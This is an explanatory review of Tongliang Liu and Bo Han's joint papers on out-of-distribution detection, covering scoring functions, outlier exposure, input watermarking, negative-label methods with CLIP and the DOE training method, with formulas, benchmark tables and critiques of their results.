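# Tongliang Liu and Bo Han's research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs

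## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what have Liu and Han's group published on it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model can assign. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Tongliang Liu, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sydney, and Bo Han, who directs a research group at Hong Kong Baptist University, published about a dozen joint papers on it between 2022 and 2025. Some of their methods change the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. Others retrain the model on images from outside its classes, or compare an image with words for things outside those classes.

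### Why a classifier answers when nothing fits

A classifier with $c$ classes turns an input $x$ into $c$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$, called logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

These probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". If a classifier of cats, dogs and horses is given a photograph of a teapot, it still assigns all of the probability to those three classes.

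This would do little harm if a teapot got a probability of one third for each class, but often one class gets much more. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right class on the training images. Its objective has no term for any other image, so training doesn't directly control the logits for a teapot. The exponential then magnifies small differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 5 above the runner-up's is about 148 times as probable. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, note that deep classifiers tend to give high-confidence predictions on anomalous inputs, which makes the top probability a poor guide to whether the prediction can be trusted.

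The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the "closed-world assumption" that test inputs come from the same categories as the training set. A diagnostic system built on that assumption will classify an unknown disease as one of the diseases it was trained on. When a self-driving car meets an unknown kind of scene, it should hand control to a human rather than treat the scene as a known kind.

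In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind, and from the classes, that a model was trained to recognise. In the papers that follow, out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs whose true class is not one of those classes. This definition is narrower than the name suggests. A blurred photograph of a cat is not OOD for the cat, dog and horse classifier, because it still shows a cat. A sharp photograph of a cat that the model labels a dog is not OOD either. Lu and colleagues treat that as misclassification detection, a separate problem about errors on familiar classes.

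Some OOD inputs are much harder to spot than others. Researchers call OOD inputs that closely resemble ID data near-OOD. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are two standard collections of tiny colour photographs, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. They share no classes, but CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.

### Scores, thresholds and the two measures

A detector of this kind needs a score, a number $s(x)$ computed from the model's response to the input, and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts $x$ as ID if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*, the earliest of the joint papers, work mainly with two scores that other researchers had proposed before them. The maximum-softmax score is simply the model's top probability:

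$$s_{\text{SM}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The free-energy score goes back to the logits, exponentiates them, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

$$s_{\text{FE}}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp f_k(x)$$

(The general formula has a temperature parameter, which is 1 here.)

A three-class model might give one input the logits (6, 1, 0) and another the logits (2, −3, −4). Each logit in the second set is 4 lower than in the first. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.991 and the maximum-softmax score cannot separate them. Their energy scores do differ, at 6.01 and 2.01. This difference helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they tend to produce smaller logits than familiar ones.

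Whether that condition holds is an empirical matter. Wang and colleagues say that the free energy follows the density of the inputs "to some extent" and is less prone to overconfidence. But it has its own weakness, since it can be high even when the prediction favors no class. Logits of (6, 6, 6) give each class a probability of one third, yet the energy score is 7.10, higher than for either input above. The two scores are related by $\log s_{\text{SM}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - s_{\text{FE}}(x)$, so they differ exactly in how they treat the size of the largest logit.

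Researchers compare detectors by running them on a test set of ID images and several sets of OOD images, and they report two main metrics.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. For example, if the threshold accepts 9,500 of 10,000 ID images and 2,000 of 10,000 OOD images, FPR95 is 20%. The share of accepted inputs that are OOD also depends on the ratio of OOD to ID inputs. At an FPR95 of 20%, about 4% of accepted inputs are OOD if there is one OOD input for every five ID inputs, and about 17% are if there are equal numbers of each.

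AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

### Outlier exposure

Both scores work on a model whose training never involved an outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, outlier exposure (OE), shows the classifier a large set of images from outside its classes and teaches it to be unsure about them. Writing $p(x)$ for the vector of softmax probabilities, the objective to minimise is

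$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(U; p(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over labelled ID examples. It is small when the model puts high probability on the correct class $y$. The second term averages over the outlier set $D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$. $U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{c}\sum_k \log p_k(x')$, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. For three classes the minimum is $\log 3$, or 1.10. An outlier with the logits (6, 1, 0) from the earlier example has a cross-entropy of 3.68, so training pushes those logits closer together. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outlier term counts relative to the classification loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0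 for text, and classification accuracy fell only negligibly.

For most of the image experiments they trained a classifier normally and then fine-tuned a copy with this objective for ten epochs (passes through the data). The outliers for the house-number and CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For the other two they used a version of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, with about 22,000 classes. They scored inputs by maximum softmax before and after:

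| Classifier trained on | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The later papers by Liu and Han's group instead report the share of outliers wrongly accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, so the two sets of FPR95 figures are not directly comparable. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

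The gains are large, even though the test outliers differed from those used in training. The house-number classifier had seen only natural photographs as outliers, yet it could detect emojis and letters from street signs. Training on outliers therefore helps at least partly with new kinds, though how much seems to depend on which outliers are used. When the same researchers trained with images distorted by noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. On CIFAR-100, even with a web-scale outlier set, the classifier still wrongly flagged more than a third of familiar images as outliers.

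The outliers available for training are surrogates for the ones a deployed model will meet, and the second term of the objective constrains the model's output only on the surrogates. For other outliers, the developer relies on generalisation. Much of the later work starts from this limitation. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out that surrogate outliers typically deviate from the test outliers, which can weaken OE. A big web collection is also likely to contain some of the model's own classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove the CIFAR images from theirs before using it. Lan, Hu and colleagues go further in *C-WOE*, saying that acquiring clean, well-curated outliers is often infeasible, particularly for large and complex systems.

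### The people

Liu is better known for work other than OOD detection. Liu's home page from about 2024 lists six areas of emphasis, starting with learning from noisy labels (training data in which some class labels are wrong), and OOD detection is not among them. Liu and Han have also written together on noisy labels, including a monograph with Masashi Sugiyama for MIT Press.

OOD detection is more central to the work of Han's group. Han is an associate professor at Hong Kong Baptist University and directs its TMLR group, which works on trustworthy machine learning and reasoning, according to slides for a tutorial at the AAAI conference (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). On the group's news page, Han lists six papers as representative of its "research flavors". Two of them are about OOD detection, the watermarking paper and a theoretical paper that Liu did not co-author.

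Three people are first author on more than one of the papers, and Han marks all three as students he advised or co-advised. Qizhou Wang led the watermarking paper and much of the work on outlier exposure. Jianing Zhu, who did a PhD in the group and then became a postdoc at the University of Texas at Austin, led two papers in 2023. Xue Jiang led one in 2023 and another in 2024.

The "Liu" in "Wang, Liu and colleagues" is Feng Liu of the University of Melbourne, not Tongliang Liu. Feng Liu co-authored five of the joint papers and lists OOD detection among his research themes.

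### The joint papers, 2022 to 2025

The conference papers below appear with both names on the *Liu, Tongliang* and *Han, Bo* pages of ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers. The last entry is a journal article from outside that index.

- NeurIPS 2022: *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*, first author Qizhou Wang. One learned pattern goes on top of every input.
- ICLR 2023: *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, known as DOE, first author Qizhou Wang. Training seeks out the worst-case outliers.
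- ICML 2023: *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Data Through In-Distribution Class Prior*, first author Xue Jiang.
- ICML 2023: *Unleashing Mask*, first author Jianing Zhu, on detection ability that a model may lose in the course of training.
- NeurIPS 2023: *Diversified Outlier Exposure*, or DivOE, first author Jianing Zhu. The method extrapolates from the available outliers to more varied ones.
- NeurIPS 2023: *Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-Distribution Sources*, or ATOL, first author Haotian Zheng, with Wang second. It deals with generated outliers that may be faulty.
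- ICLR 2024: *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, or NegLabel, first author Xue Jiang. Words for other things serve as negative labels.
- ICLR 2024: *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, first author Jun Nie.
- ICML 2024: *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models*, first author Chentao Cao.
- NeurIPS 2024: *What if the Input Is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, first author Boxuan Zhang, with Zhu second.
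- AAAI 2025: *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first author Zhipeng Zou.
- 2025, journal article: *W-DOE*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), a further development of outlier exposure.

The two 2025 papers are Liu and Han's newest joint work on OOD detection. As of July, neither researcher's index page listed a 2026 paper on the subject, but the index omits some journal papers, including *W-DOE*.

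Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but it is fairly consistent here. Tongliang Liu is never first or last author, while Han is last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher, on nine of the twelve papers. Tongliang Liu's clearest leading role is on the watermarking paper, where he and Han are the corresponding authors and Qizhou Wang and Feng Liu are equal contributors. On DOE, Tongliang Liu is sixth of eight authors, and the corresponding authors are Junjie Ye and Han.

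Both researchers also publish on the subject separately. Liu co-wrote *C-WOE* and a 2024 paper about "channel-aware typical features" without Han. Han's papers without Liu include *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022. Zhen Fang, the first author of that paper and a co-author of NegLabel, is still working on negative labels at the University of Technology Sydney. Peng, Lu and colleagues there describe comparison with negative labels as a popular approach in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), and argue that the field is still far from solving false negatives among those labels.

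## Can a model detect unfamiliar inputs without changing its weights?

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and the outliers to retrain it on may be hard to get. Several of the joint papers therefore leave the model's weights unchanged. Watermarking alters the input image instead, and NegLabel alters the list of words that a vision-language model compares with the image.

### One pattern for every image

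Watermarking builds on reprogramming, in which a suitable change to the inputs lets a trained model perform a new task. Wang and colleagues cite an ImageNet classifier that other researchers reprogrammed for biomedical images, and they apply the same effect to OOD detection.

The watermark $w$ is an array of numbers with the same shape as an input image. The detector adds it to every test image $x$ and computes the usual score on $x + w$. An older method, ODIN, also alters its inputs, but it needs extra passes through the network to compute a new alteration for each image, whereas a finished watermark only has to be added.

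To learn $w$, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_i \ell_{\text{ID}}(x_i + w,\, y_i) + \beta \sum_j \ell_{\text{OOD}}(\epsilon_j + w)$$

Here the $x_i$ are ID training images with labels $y_i$, the $\epsilon_j$ are samples of Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum is small when ID images with the watermark added score high, and the second is small when the watermark with only noise added scores low. For the maximum-softmax score, both losses come from outlier exposure, but training changes only the watermark $w$, not the model's weights. For the energy score, the losses are $\sum_k \exp(-f_k/T_1)$, which falls as the logits rise, and $\sum_k \exp(f_k/T_2)$, which falls as they drop, with temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$.

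The search starts from faint random noise. Each step computes the gradient of the loss for every value in $w$ and keeps only its sign:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_w L(w))$$

Every value therefore moves by the same amount $\alpha$, however small its gradient. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because optimisation over inputs easily gets stuck at poor solutions. They combine it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which first finds a small shift $\kappa$, of length at most $\rho$, that raises the loss about as much as possible. The update then uses the gradient at $w + \kappa$ instead of at $w$. This favours watermarks whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

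Both precautions help if the settings are mild. With softmax scoring on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 lowered average FPR95 from 48.7% to 38.7%. Sharpness-aware minimisation with $\rho = 1$ lowered it from 43.0% to 39.1%, but $\rho = 5$ raised it to 60.0%, worse than having no watermark.

$L(w)$ includes no outliers. The method assumes that if the watermark scores high with familiar content and low without it, it should also score low on top of unfamiliar content. But nothing in the loss constrains the score of, for example, a photograph of a teapot plus $w$, and some of the teapot's edges, surfaces and colours also occur in ID images.

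### Where the watermark helps and where it fails

Wang and colleagues tested the watermarks on five sets of outliers: three of scenes, one of textures, and the SVHN house numbers. The average FPR95 fell in every setting:

| Classifier trained on | Score | FPR95 without watermark | FPR95 with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 55.70% | 42.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy | 37.67% | 23.69% |
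| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 82.97% | 79.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy | 81.61% | 77.07% |
| ImageNet | softmax | 54.93% | 40.50% |
| ImageNet | energy | 52.73% | 43.23% |

On CIFAR-100 the detector still accepts more than three quarters of the outliers.

The softmax results behind the ImageNet average vary widely. On two of the scene sets, iSUN and LSUN, FPR95 fell from above 50% to below 12%. It fell by only 3 points on Places365 and 6 on the textures. On SVHN it rose from 28.49% to 44.58%, so the watermark made the detector accept many more house numbers as in-distribution. The watermark learned for the energy score instead cut FPR95 on SVHN from 27.60% to 12.85%. Developers can't tell whether a watermark will help or hurt without examples of the outliers they'll meet.

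Watermarks also transfer poorly between datasets. When Wang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 watermark on CIFAR-100 with softmax scoring, FPR95 was 94.79%, compared with 82.97% without a watermark. A detector that ignored its input would get 95%. Watermarks transfer better between scoring methods. On CIFAR-10, a watermark learned for the energy score worked slightly better with softmax scoring than the watermark learned for softmax.

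The near-OOD test, with CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, is harder to interpret because the softmax baseline looks anomalously weak. Without a watermark, softmax scoring has an AUROC of only 55.47%, barely above chance, while energy scoring reaches 86.49%. Both scores come from the same logits, and on the five ordinary outlier sets they were less than a point apart, at 89.82% for softmax and 90.56% for energy. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a similar softmax average, 89.3%, over their own mix of outliers. CIFAR-100 images are harder than most, but that alone would not explain why softmax drops by about 34 points and energy by only about 4.

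This matters because the biggest near-OOD gain starts from that baseline. The best variant supplements the noise with ID images rotated by 90 degrees, which serve as made-up outliers, and raises the softmax AUROC to 65.69%. That is still far below the energy score's AUROC with no watermark. The standard watermark lowers the softmax AUROC to 53.16%. With the energy score, the rotated images raise AUROC by 2.4 points to 88.90%. This gain is probably the better guide to how watermarking affects near-OOD detection.

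### Words as negative labels

Vision-language models offer another way to detect unfamiliar inputs without changing weights, because adding a class takes only its name and no training. CLIP, the best-known such model, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector $h$ with the vector $e_i$ of each class name and picks the name with the highest cosine similarity.

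An earlier detector, MCM, applied softmax to the similarities with the ID names alone, which brings back the teapot problem. NegLabel, the method that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced, adds thousands of names for other things. (The second author is again Feng Liu; Tongliang Liu is fifth of seven.)

The candidates are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the cosine distance to every ID label and takes the 5th percentile. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest class. Using only the closest class would let one odd class name rule out a useful word. The algorithm then keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances. This removes words close to the ID labels, which ID images would also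 match.

The score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the $K$ ID labels rather than the $M$ negative ones, whose vectors are $\tilde e_j$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \tilde e_j)/\tau}}$$

CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow range, typically around 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatch. The temperature $\tau = 0.01$ magnifies these differences, so raising a similarity by 0.05 multiplies its term by 148. The numerator sums over all the ID labels, so mistaking a husky for a malamute doesn't hurt detection if both are ID labels.

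Some ID images will match a negative label by accident. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to its own label and 0.20 to every other word would score 0.70. If one of the 10,000 negative labels also reached 0.30, the score would drop to 0.42. To limit this effect, Jiang and colleagues split the negative labels into 100 groups of 100, compute a score within each group, and average the results. In the example, the accidental match then lowers the score only from 0.996 to 0.991, because it affects one group out of 100. Grouping also weakens the effect of a single correct match on an outlier, but it still improved FPR95 overall, from 28.19% to 25.40%.

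NegLabel's main result is an average FPR95 of 25.40% and AUROC of 94.21% across four outlier sets, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID data. MCM had an FPR95 of 43.93%, and CLIPN, which trains an additional text encoder on extra data, had 31.10%. NegLabel's FPR95 was 1.91% on iNaturalist, which here consists of plants, 20.53% and 35.59% on two sets of scenes, and 43.56% on textures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the iNaturalist result to ImageNet's many animals and foods, whose names are far from those of plants. Scene photographs often contain several things besides their labelled subject, some of them close to ID classes.

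NegLabel also performs well when images of the familiar classes are in a different style. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes, its FPR95 was 27.42%, compared with 70.13% for MCM.

### Why thousands of words should help

Jiang and colleagues support the method with a simplified model that only counts matches. An image matches a negative label if their similarity passes a threshold. In the model, ID images match each label with probability $p_1$, and outliers with a slightly higher probability $p_2$. If matches are independent, the number of matches among $M$ labels follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is $p_1$ for ID images and $p_2$ for outliers.

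Suppose the match rate is 1.0% for ID images and 1.3% for outliers. With 10,000 words, an ID image has about 100 matches and an outlier about 130, with standard deviations of 10 and 11. The gap is around three standard deviations, and counting matches alone gives an AUROC of about 98%. With 100 words, the means are 1.0 and 1.3 and the standard deviations are about 1, so the two distributions overlap almost completely and the AUROC is about 58%. More words help because the gap between the means grows in proportion to the number of words, $M$, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

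This result depends heavily on the assumption that words match independently. An image that matches "rose" will probably also match other words for roses and shrubs. Suppose the 10,000 words form groups of ten that always match together. The means are still 100 and 130, but there are only 1,000 independent chances to match, so the standard deviations grow to about 31 and 36 and the AUROC drops to about 74%. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues let the match rate differ from word to word, but they still add up the variances as if the matches were independent. They acknowledge that added words eventually overlap in meaning with earlier ones.

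They also ran the count-only score on the real benchmark, where its AUROC was 78.12%. It reached 98.97% on the plants but only 62.04% on Places. So counting captures part of the effect, but the full score also needs the strength of each similarity and the comparison with the ID labels.

The experiments on the number of words depart from the simple model too. This table compares the words farthest from the ID labels with words drawn at random from WordNet:

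| Negative labels | FPR95, farthest words | FPR95, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The 100 words farthest from the ID labels give an AUROC of 53.16%, barely better than chance, because they are far from everything, including outliers. A hundred random words do about as well as MCM. Careful selection helps only when thousands of words are used, and beyond 10,000 it starts to include words closer to the ID labels.

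### Asking a language model for the outliers

WordNet contains no information about which outliers are likely. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), another of the joint papers, takes its negative labels from a language model instead. Its method, EOE, gives GPT-3.5 the ID class names and asks for other classes that look similar. For a horse, GPT-3.5 might suggest a zebra. The score is the highest softmax probability among the ID labels minus a quarter of the highest among the suggested labels.

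The suggestions don't have to name the actual outliers. In one test, the language model suggested "submarine". Photographs of steam locomotives, which were not on the ID list, matched that word best and so scored low. On ImageNet, EOE had an FPR95 of 30.09%, better than MCM's 42.77% in the same experiments but worse than NegLabel's 25.40%.

It does much worse on fine distinctions. Cao and colleagues split four specialised datasets in half, so that 100 bird species, for example, were ID and the other 100 OOD. FPR95 averaged 60.52% across the four datasets and was 74.74% for the birds. Even when they supplied the true names of the outlier classes, it averaged 40.01% and was 61.23% for the birds. Better guesses at the names can't fix the remaining error, which comes from CLIP's limited ability to tell one species from another.

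EOE also depends on a language model with knowledge of the ID classes. It has separate prompts for distant, near and fine-grained outliers, so the developer has to know roughly which kind to expect. Cao and colleagues report that EOE still beats MCM in most cases when it uses only the prompt for distant outliers.

### Outside the list, or outside the training data?

These methods count an input as "out-of-distribution" if it fits none of the labels the developer supplied, even if similar inputs were in the model's training data. Cao and colleagues describe CLIP's training set as 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, which very likely included plenty of plants. When "oak" is missing from the label list, NegLabel can flag a photograph of an oak because CLIP has learned what oaks look like. If the developer adds "oak" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution,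 with no change to the model.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet may contain the names of the test outliers, and that a vision-language model may have had similar images in its training data. They consider the test fair as long as the word list is large and general, and suggest that developers who can guess the likely outliers add those names by hand. When they included all the true outlier names among the negative labels, FPR95 fell to 14.69%.

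Many systems need to detect images that fall outside a given set of categories. A system that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, none of which includes oaks, should reject an oak whether or not CLIP has learned about oaks. But good results on this task don't show whether the method works for things when CLIP has learned neither their appearance nor their name. There may be no negative label that fits such an image well, and its score could fall on either side of the threshold.

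### Later tests and successors

NegLabel's results depend on the sentence around each label. Its FPR95 of 25.40% comes from prompts like "The nice dog." With "A photo of a dog." the rate is 36.78%, which is worse than CLIPN's, and with "A dark photo of a dog." it is 54.00%. Jiang and colleagues compared eight such templates on the ImageNet benchmark itself and used the best one, so 25.40% is somewhat lower than the rate to expect on a new set of outliers.

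Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found the same weakness in a related detector, which also compares images with ID and OOD prompts. Noise and blur in the images mostly did little damage, but rewording the ID prompts did more. AUROC tended to fall further when the new wording was farther from the original in CLIP's text space, though the correlation was moderate (about −0.42).

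Lee and colleagues also tried adding the broad category of the ID classes to the OOD prompts, such as "pet" when the ID classes were pet breeds. Detection got markedly worse on all four datasets they tested, because the broad word also fits the ID images and so lowers their scores.

Such words are an extreme case of the false negatives that Peng and colleagues try to correct. NegLabel assumes that a word far from the ID labels in CLIP's text space is also unrelated in meaning, but distance doesn't guarantee this. Peng and colleagues instead treat the word list as a mixture of related and unrelated words. They average an image's exponentiated similarity over representative words from the list, then subtract an estimate of the related words' contribution. They make that estimate using slightly perturbed copies of the ID labels' vectors. They have to set the proportion of related words by hand,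 and they use one half.

On the ImageNet benchmark, this lowers FPR95 from 25.40% to 22.37%, while AUROC rises only from 94.21% to 94.52%. The word list matters more than the correction. With a list of common English words in place of WordNet, NegLabel's FPR95 is 48.06% and the corrected method's is 42.78%. On the plants alone, NegLabel's FPR95 rises from 1.91% to 65.43%, presumably because common words include few plant names.

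In the same comparison, the best methods that train their prompts, LAPT and NegPrompt, reach 23.40% and 23.01%. So the newer methods there beat NegLabel by two or three points of FPR95. The comparison can't establish which method is best because it omits two other successors that Peng and colleagues cite: AdaNeg, which adapts to images during testing, and a method based on a "conjugated semantic pool".

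EOE's successor has a smaller lead. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a multimodal language model images as well as class names. For distant outliers, they first have an image generator draw a suggested outlier, then use the picture to prompt for more names. Over four specialised datasets of birds, cars, food and pets, their method had an average FPR95 of 1.43%, against 1.65% for EOE with the same language model. A simple score that uses no outlier names, CLIP's highest similarity with an ID label, had 1.59%. Cao and colleagues had reported 0.21% for EOE on datasets with the same names, so differences in set-up between the two papers changed EOE's FPR95 by more than the new method improved it.

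## How can a model learn from outliers unlike those it will meet?

Three of the joint papers from 2023 present methods meant to help a model trained on some outliers detect other kinds better. DOE perturbs the classifier's weights during training on outliers, DivOE changes the pixels of some outliers, and ATOL trains on generated images, so it needs no collected outliers.

### Changing the weights to change the data

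In a typical network, a layer multiplies its input features $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and then sets negative results to zero. DOE, which Wang and colleagues call "distributional-agnostic" outlier exposure, relies on a simple identity about such layers. Suppose $W$ becomes $W(I + \alpha A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is a square matrix and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Then

$$W(I + \alpha A)\,z = W\big[(I + \alpha A)\,z\big]$$

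A perturbed layer given the original features produces the same output as the original layer given correspondingly altered features. For example, take weights (1, −1) and features (2, 1), and change the second weight to −1.5. The output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as the original weights give for the features (2, 1.5). So if a classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on an outlier while its weights are perturbed, it also learns to do so on an altered outlier that nobody had to collect.

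Not every perturbation is equally useful, so DOE looks for those that the classifier handles badly. Wang and colleagues measure this by the worst OOD regret:

$$\text{WOR}(h) = \sup_{D}\Big[L_{\text{OE}}(h; D) - \inf_{h'} L_{\text{OE}}(h'; D)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{OE}}(h; D)$ is the outlier loss of classifier $h$ on an outlier distribution $D$. The second term is the lowest loss that any classifier of the same type could reach on $D$. Subtracting it keeps the measure from emphasizing outliers that are hard for every classifier.

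Nobody can search through all outlier distributions, so DOE searches through weight perturbations $P$ of length at most 1. It minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(h_W; D_{\text{ID}}) + \lambda \max_{\|P\| \le 1}\Big[L_{\text{OE}}(h_{W+\alpha P}; D^{s}) - \min_{W'} L_{\text{OE}}(h_{W'+\alpha P}; D^{s})\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $D^s$ the surrogate outliers. The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation, and training then lowers the loss under it.

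In this version the subtraction has no effect on the search. $W'$ can be any set of weights, so $W' + \alpha P$ can be too. The minimum is therefore the same for every $P$, and the exact regret is the loss minus a constant.

DOE uses an estimate instead. It multiplies all the logits by a number $\sigma$ and squares the slope of the outlier loss at $\sigma = 1$. A steep slope means that rescaling the logits alone would lower the loss quickly, so the classifier is far from optimal. For one outlier with logits $f_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the slope is

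$$\sum_k p_k f_k - \frac{1}{c}\sum_k f_k$$

With the logits (6, 1, 0), this is 5.95 − 2.33 = 3.62, and its square is 13.1. Equal logits give 0. The search therefore favours perturbations that lead to confident predictions on the outliers. On CIFAR-100, DOE had an FPR95 of 25.74% with this estimate and 30.33% when it searched for the highest loss. Exact searches for the highest regret and the highest loss would choose the same perturbation, so the difference probably comes from the estimate and not from regret itself.

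On the CIFAR datasets, DOE fine-tunes a trained classifier for ten epochs, and the first five are ordinary outlier exposure. After that, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 ID images and 256 outliers.
2. Starting from $P = 0$, compute the gradient of the regret estimate with respect to $P$ and normalise it.
3. Blend the result into a running average of earlier perturbations, to reduce the influence of any one batch.
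4. Compute the classification loss with the actual weights and the outlier loss with the perturbed weights, then update $W$ to lower both.

The strength $\alpha$ varies randomly between 0.0001 and 0.1 from step to step. On CIFAR-100, a fixed strength of 0.1 gave an FPR95 of 53.20%, worse than ordinary outlier exposure, while 0.01 gave 27.29%.

### What the theory shows

The identity is exact for one layer, but it doesn't determine what the altered features represent. Wang and colleagues prove that the altered features have a different distribution from the originals if all the eigenvalues of $A$ are positive. They extend this result to the input images if the weight matrices are also invertible. A classifier that turns thousands of pixel values into 100 logits can't have invertible weight matrices at every layer.

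The proof also has a slip in its calculation of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence compares two densities at the same point, but the proof uses the original density at $z$ and the new density at the transformed point $z' = (I + \alpha A)z$. The result, $\log|I + \alpha A|$, where the bars denote the determinant, is the increase in entropy. For example, doubling a standard normal variable raises its entropy by 0.69, while the KL divergence is 0.32.

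The conclusion still holds, because two distributions with different entropies can't be the same. But the entropy increase is a poor measure of how new the outliers are. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.1 also raises the entropy, but only makes the photographs brighter. Wang and colleagues' lemma that deeper networks can produce larger differences also relies on this increase.

A bigger gap is that making outliers different needn't make them resemble future ones. DOE also assumes that the altered data are still valid outliers. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that nothing in the regret pulls the altered data towards ID data. But nothing prevents that shift, and the search favours confident predictions, which features typical of ID images also tend to produce. Their learning bound covers only the surrogate outliers and perturbations of them, so to extend it to unseen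 outliers, they have to assume that the perturbations are rich enough to cover many of those too. The case for DOE therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

### How much does DOE gain?

Wang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the surrogate outliers for the CIFAR classifiers and a larger version of ImageNet for the ImageNet classifier. They tested on textures, scenes and house numbers for CIFAR, and on plants, scenes and textures for ImageNet. Their main comparison scores outlier exposure by maximum softmax and DOE by the largest logit. Wang and colleagues also report FPR95 for both methods with both scores:

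| Classifier trained on | OE, softmax | OE, largest logit | DOE, softmax | DOE, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.41% | 11.07% | 7.83% | 5.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.68% | 35.95% | 30.50% | 25.38% |
| ImageNet | 73.80% | 71.25% | 65.20% | 59.83% |

The headline gain on CIFAR-100 is 20 points, from 45.68% to 25.38%. When both methods use the largest logit as their score, the gain is under 11 points, so nearly half of it comes from the change of score. DOE still does better in every comparison where both methods use the same score.

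The CIFAR-100 result may also somewhat overstate DOE's performance. Over five runs, DOE's FPR95 averaged 29.3%. On house numbers it was 28.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 19.20% in the main results. Chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so something in the set-up probably differed.

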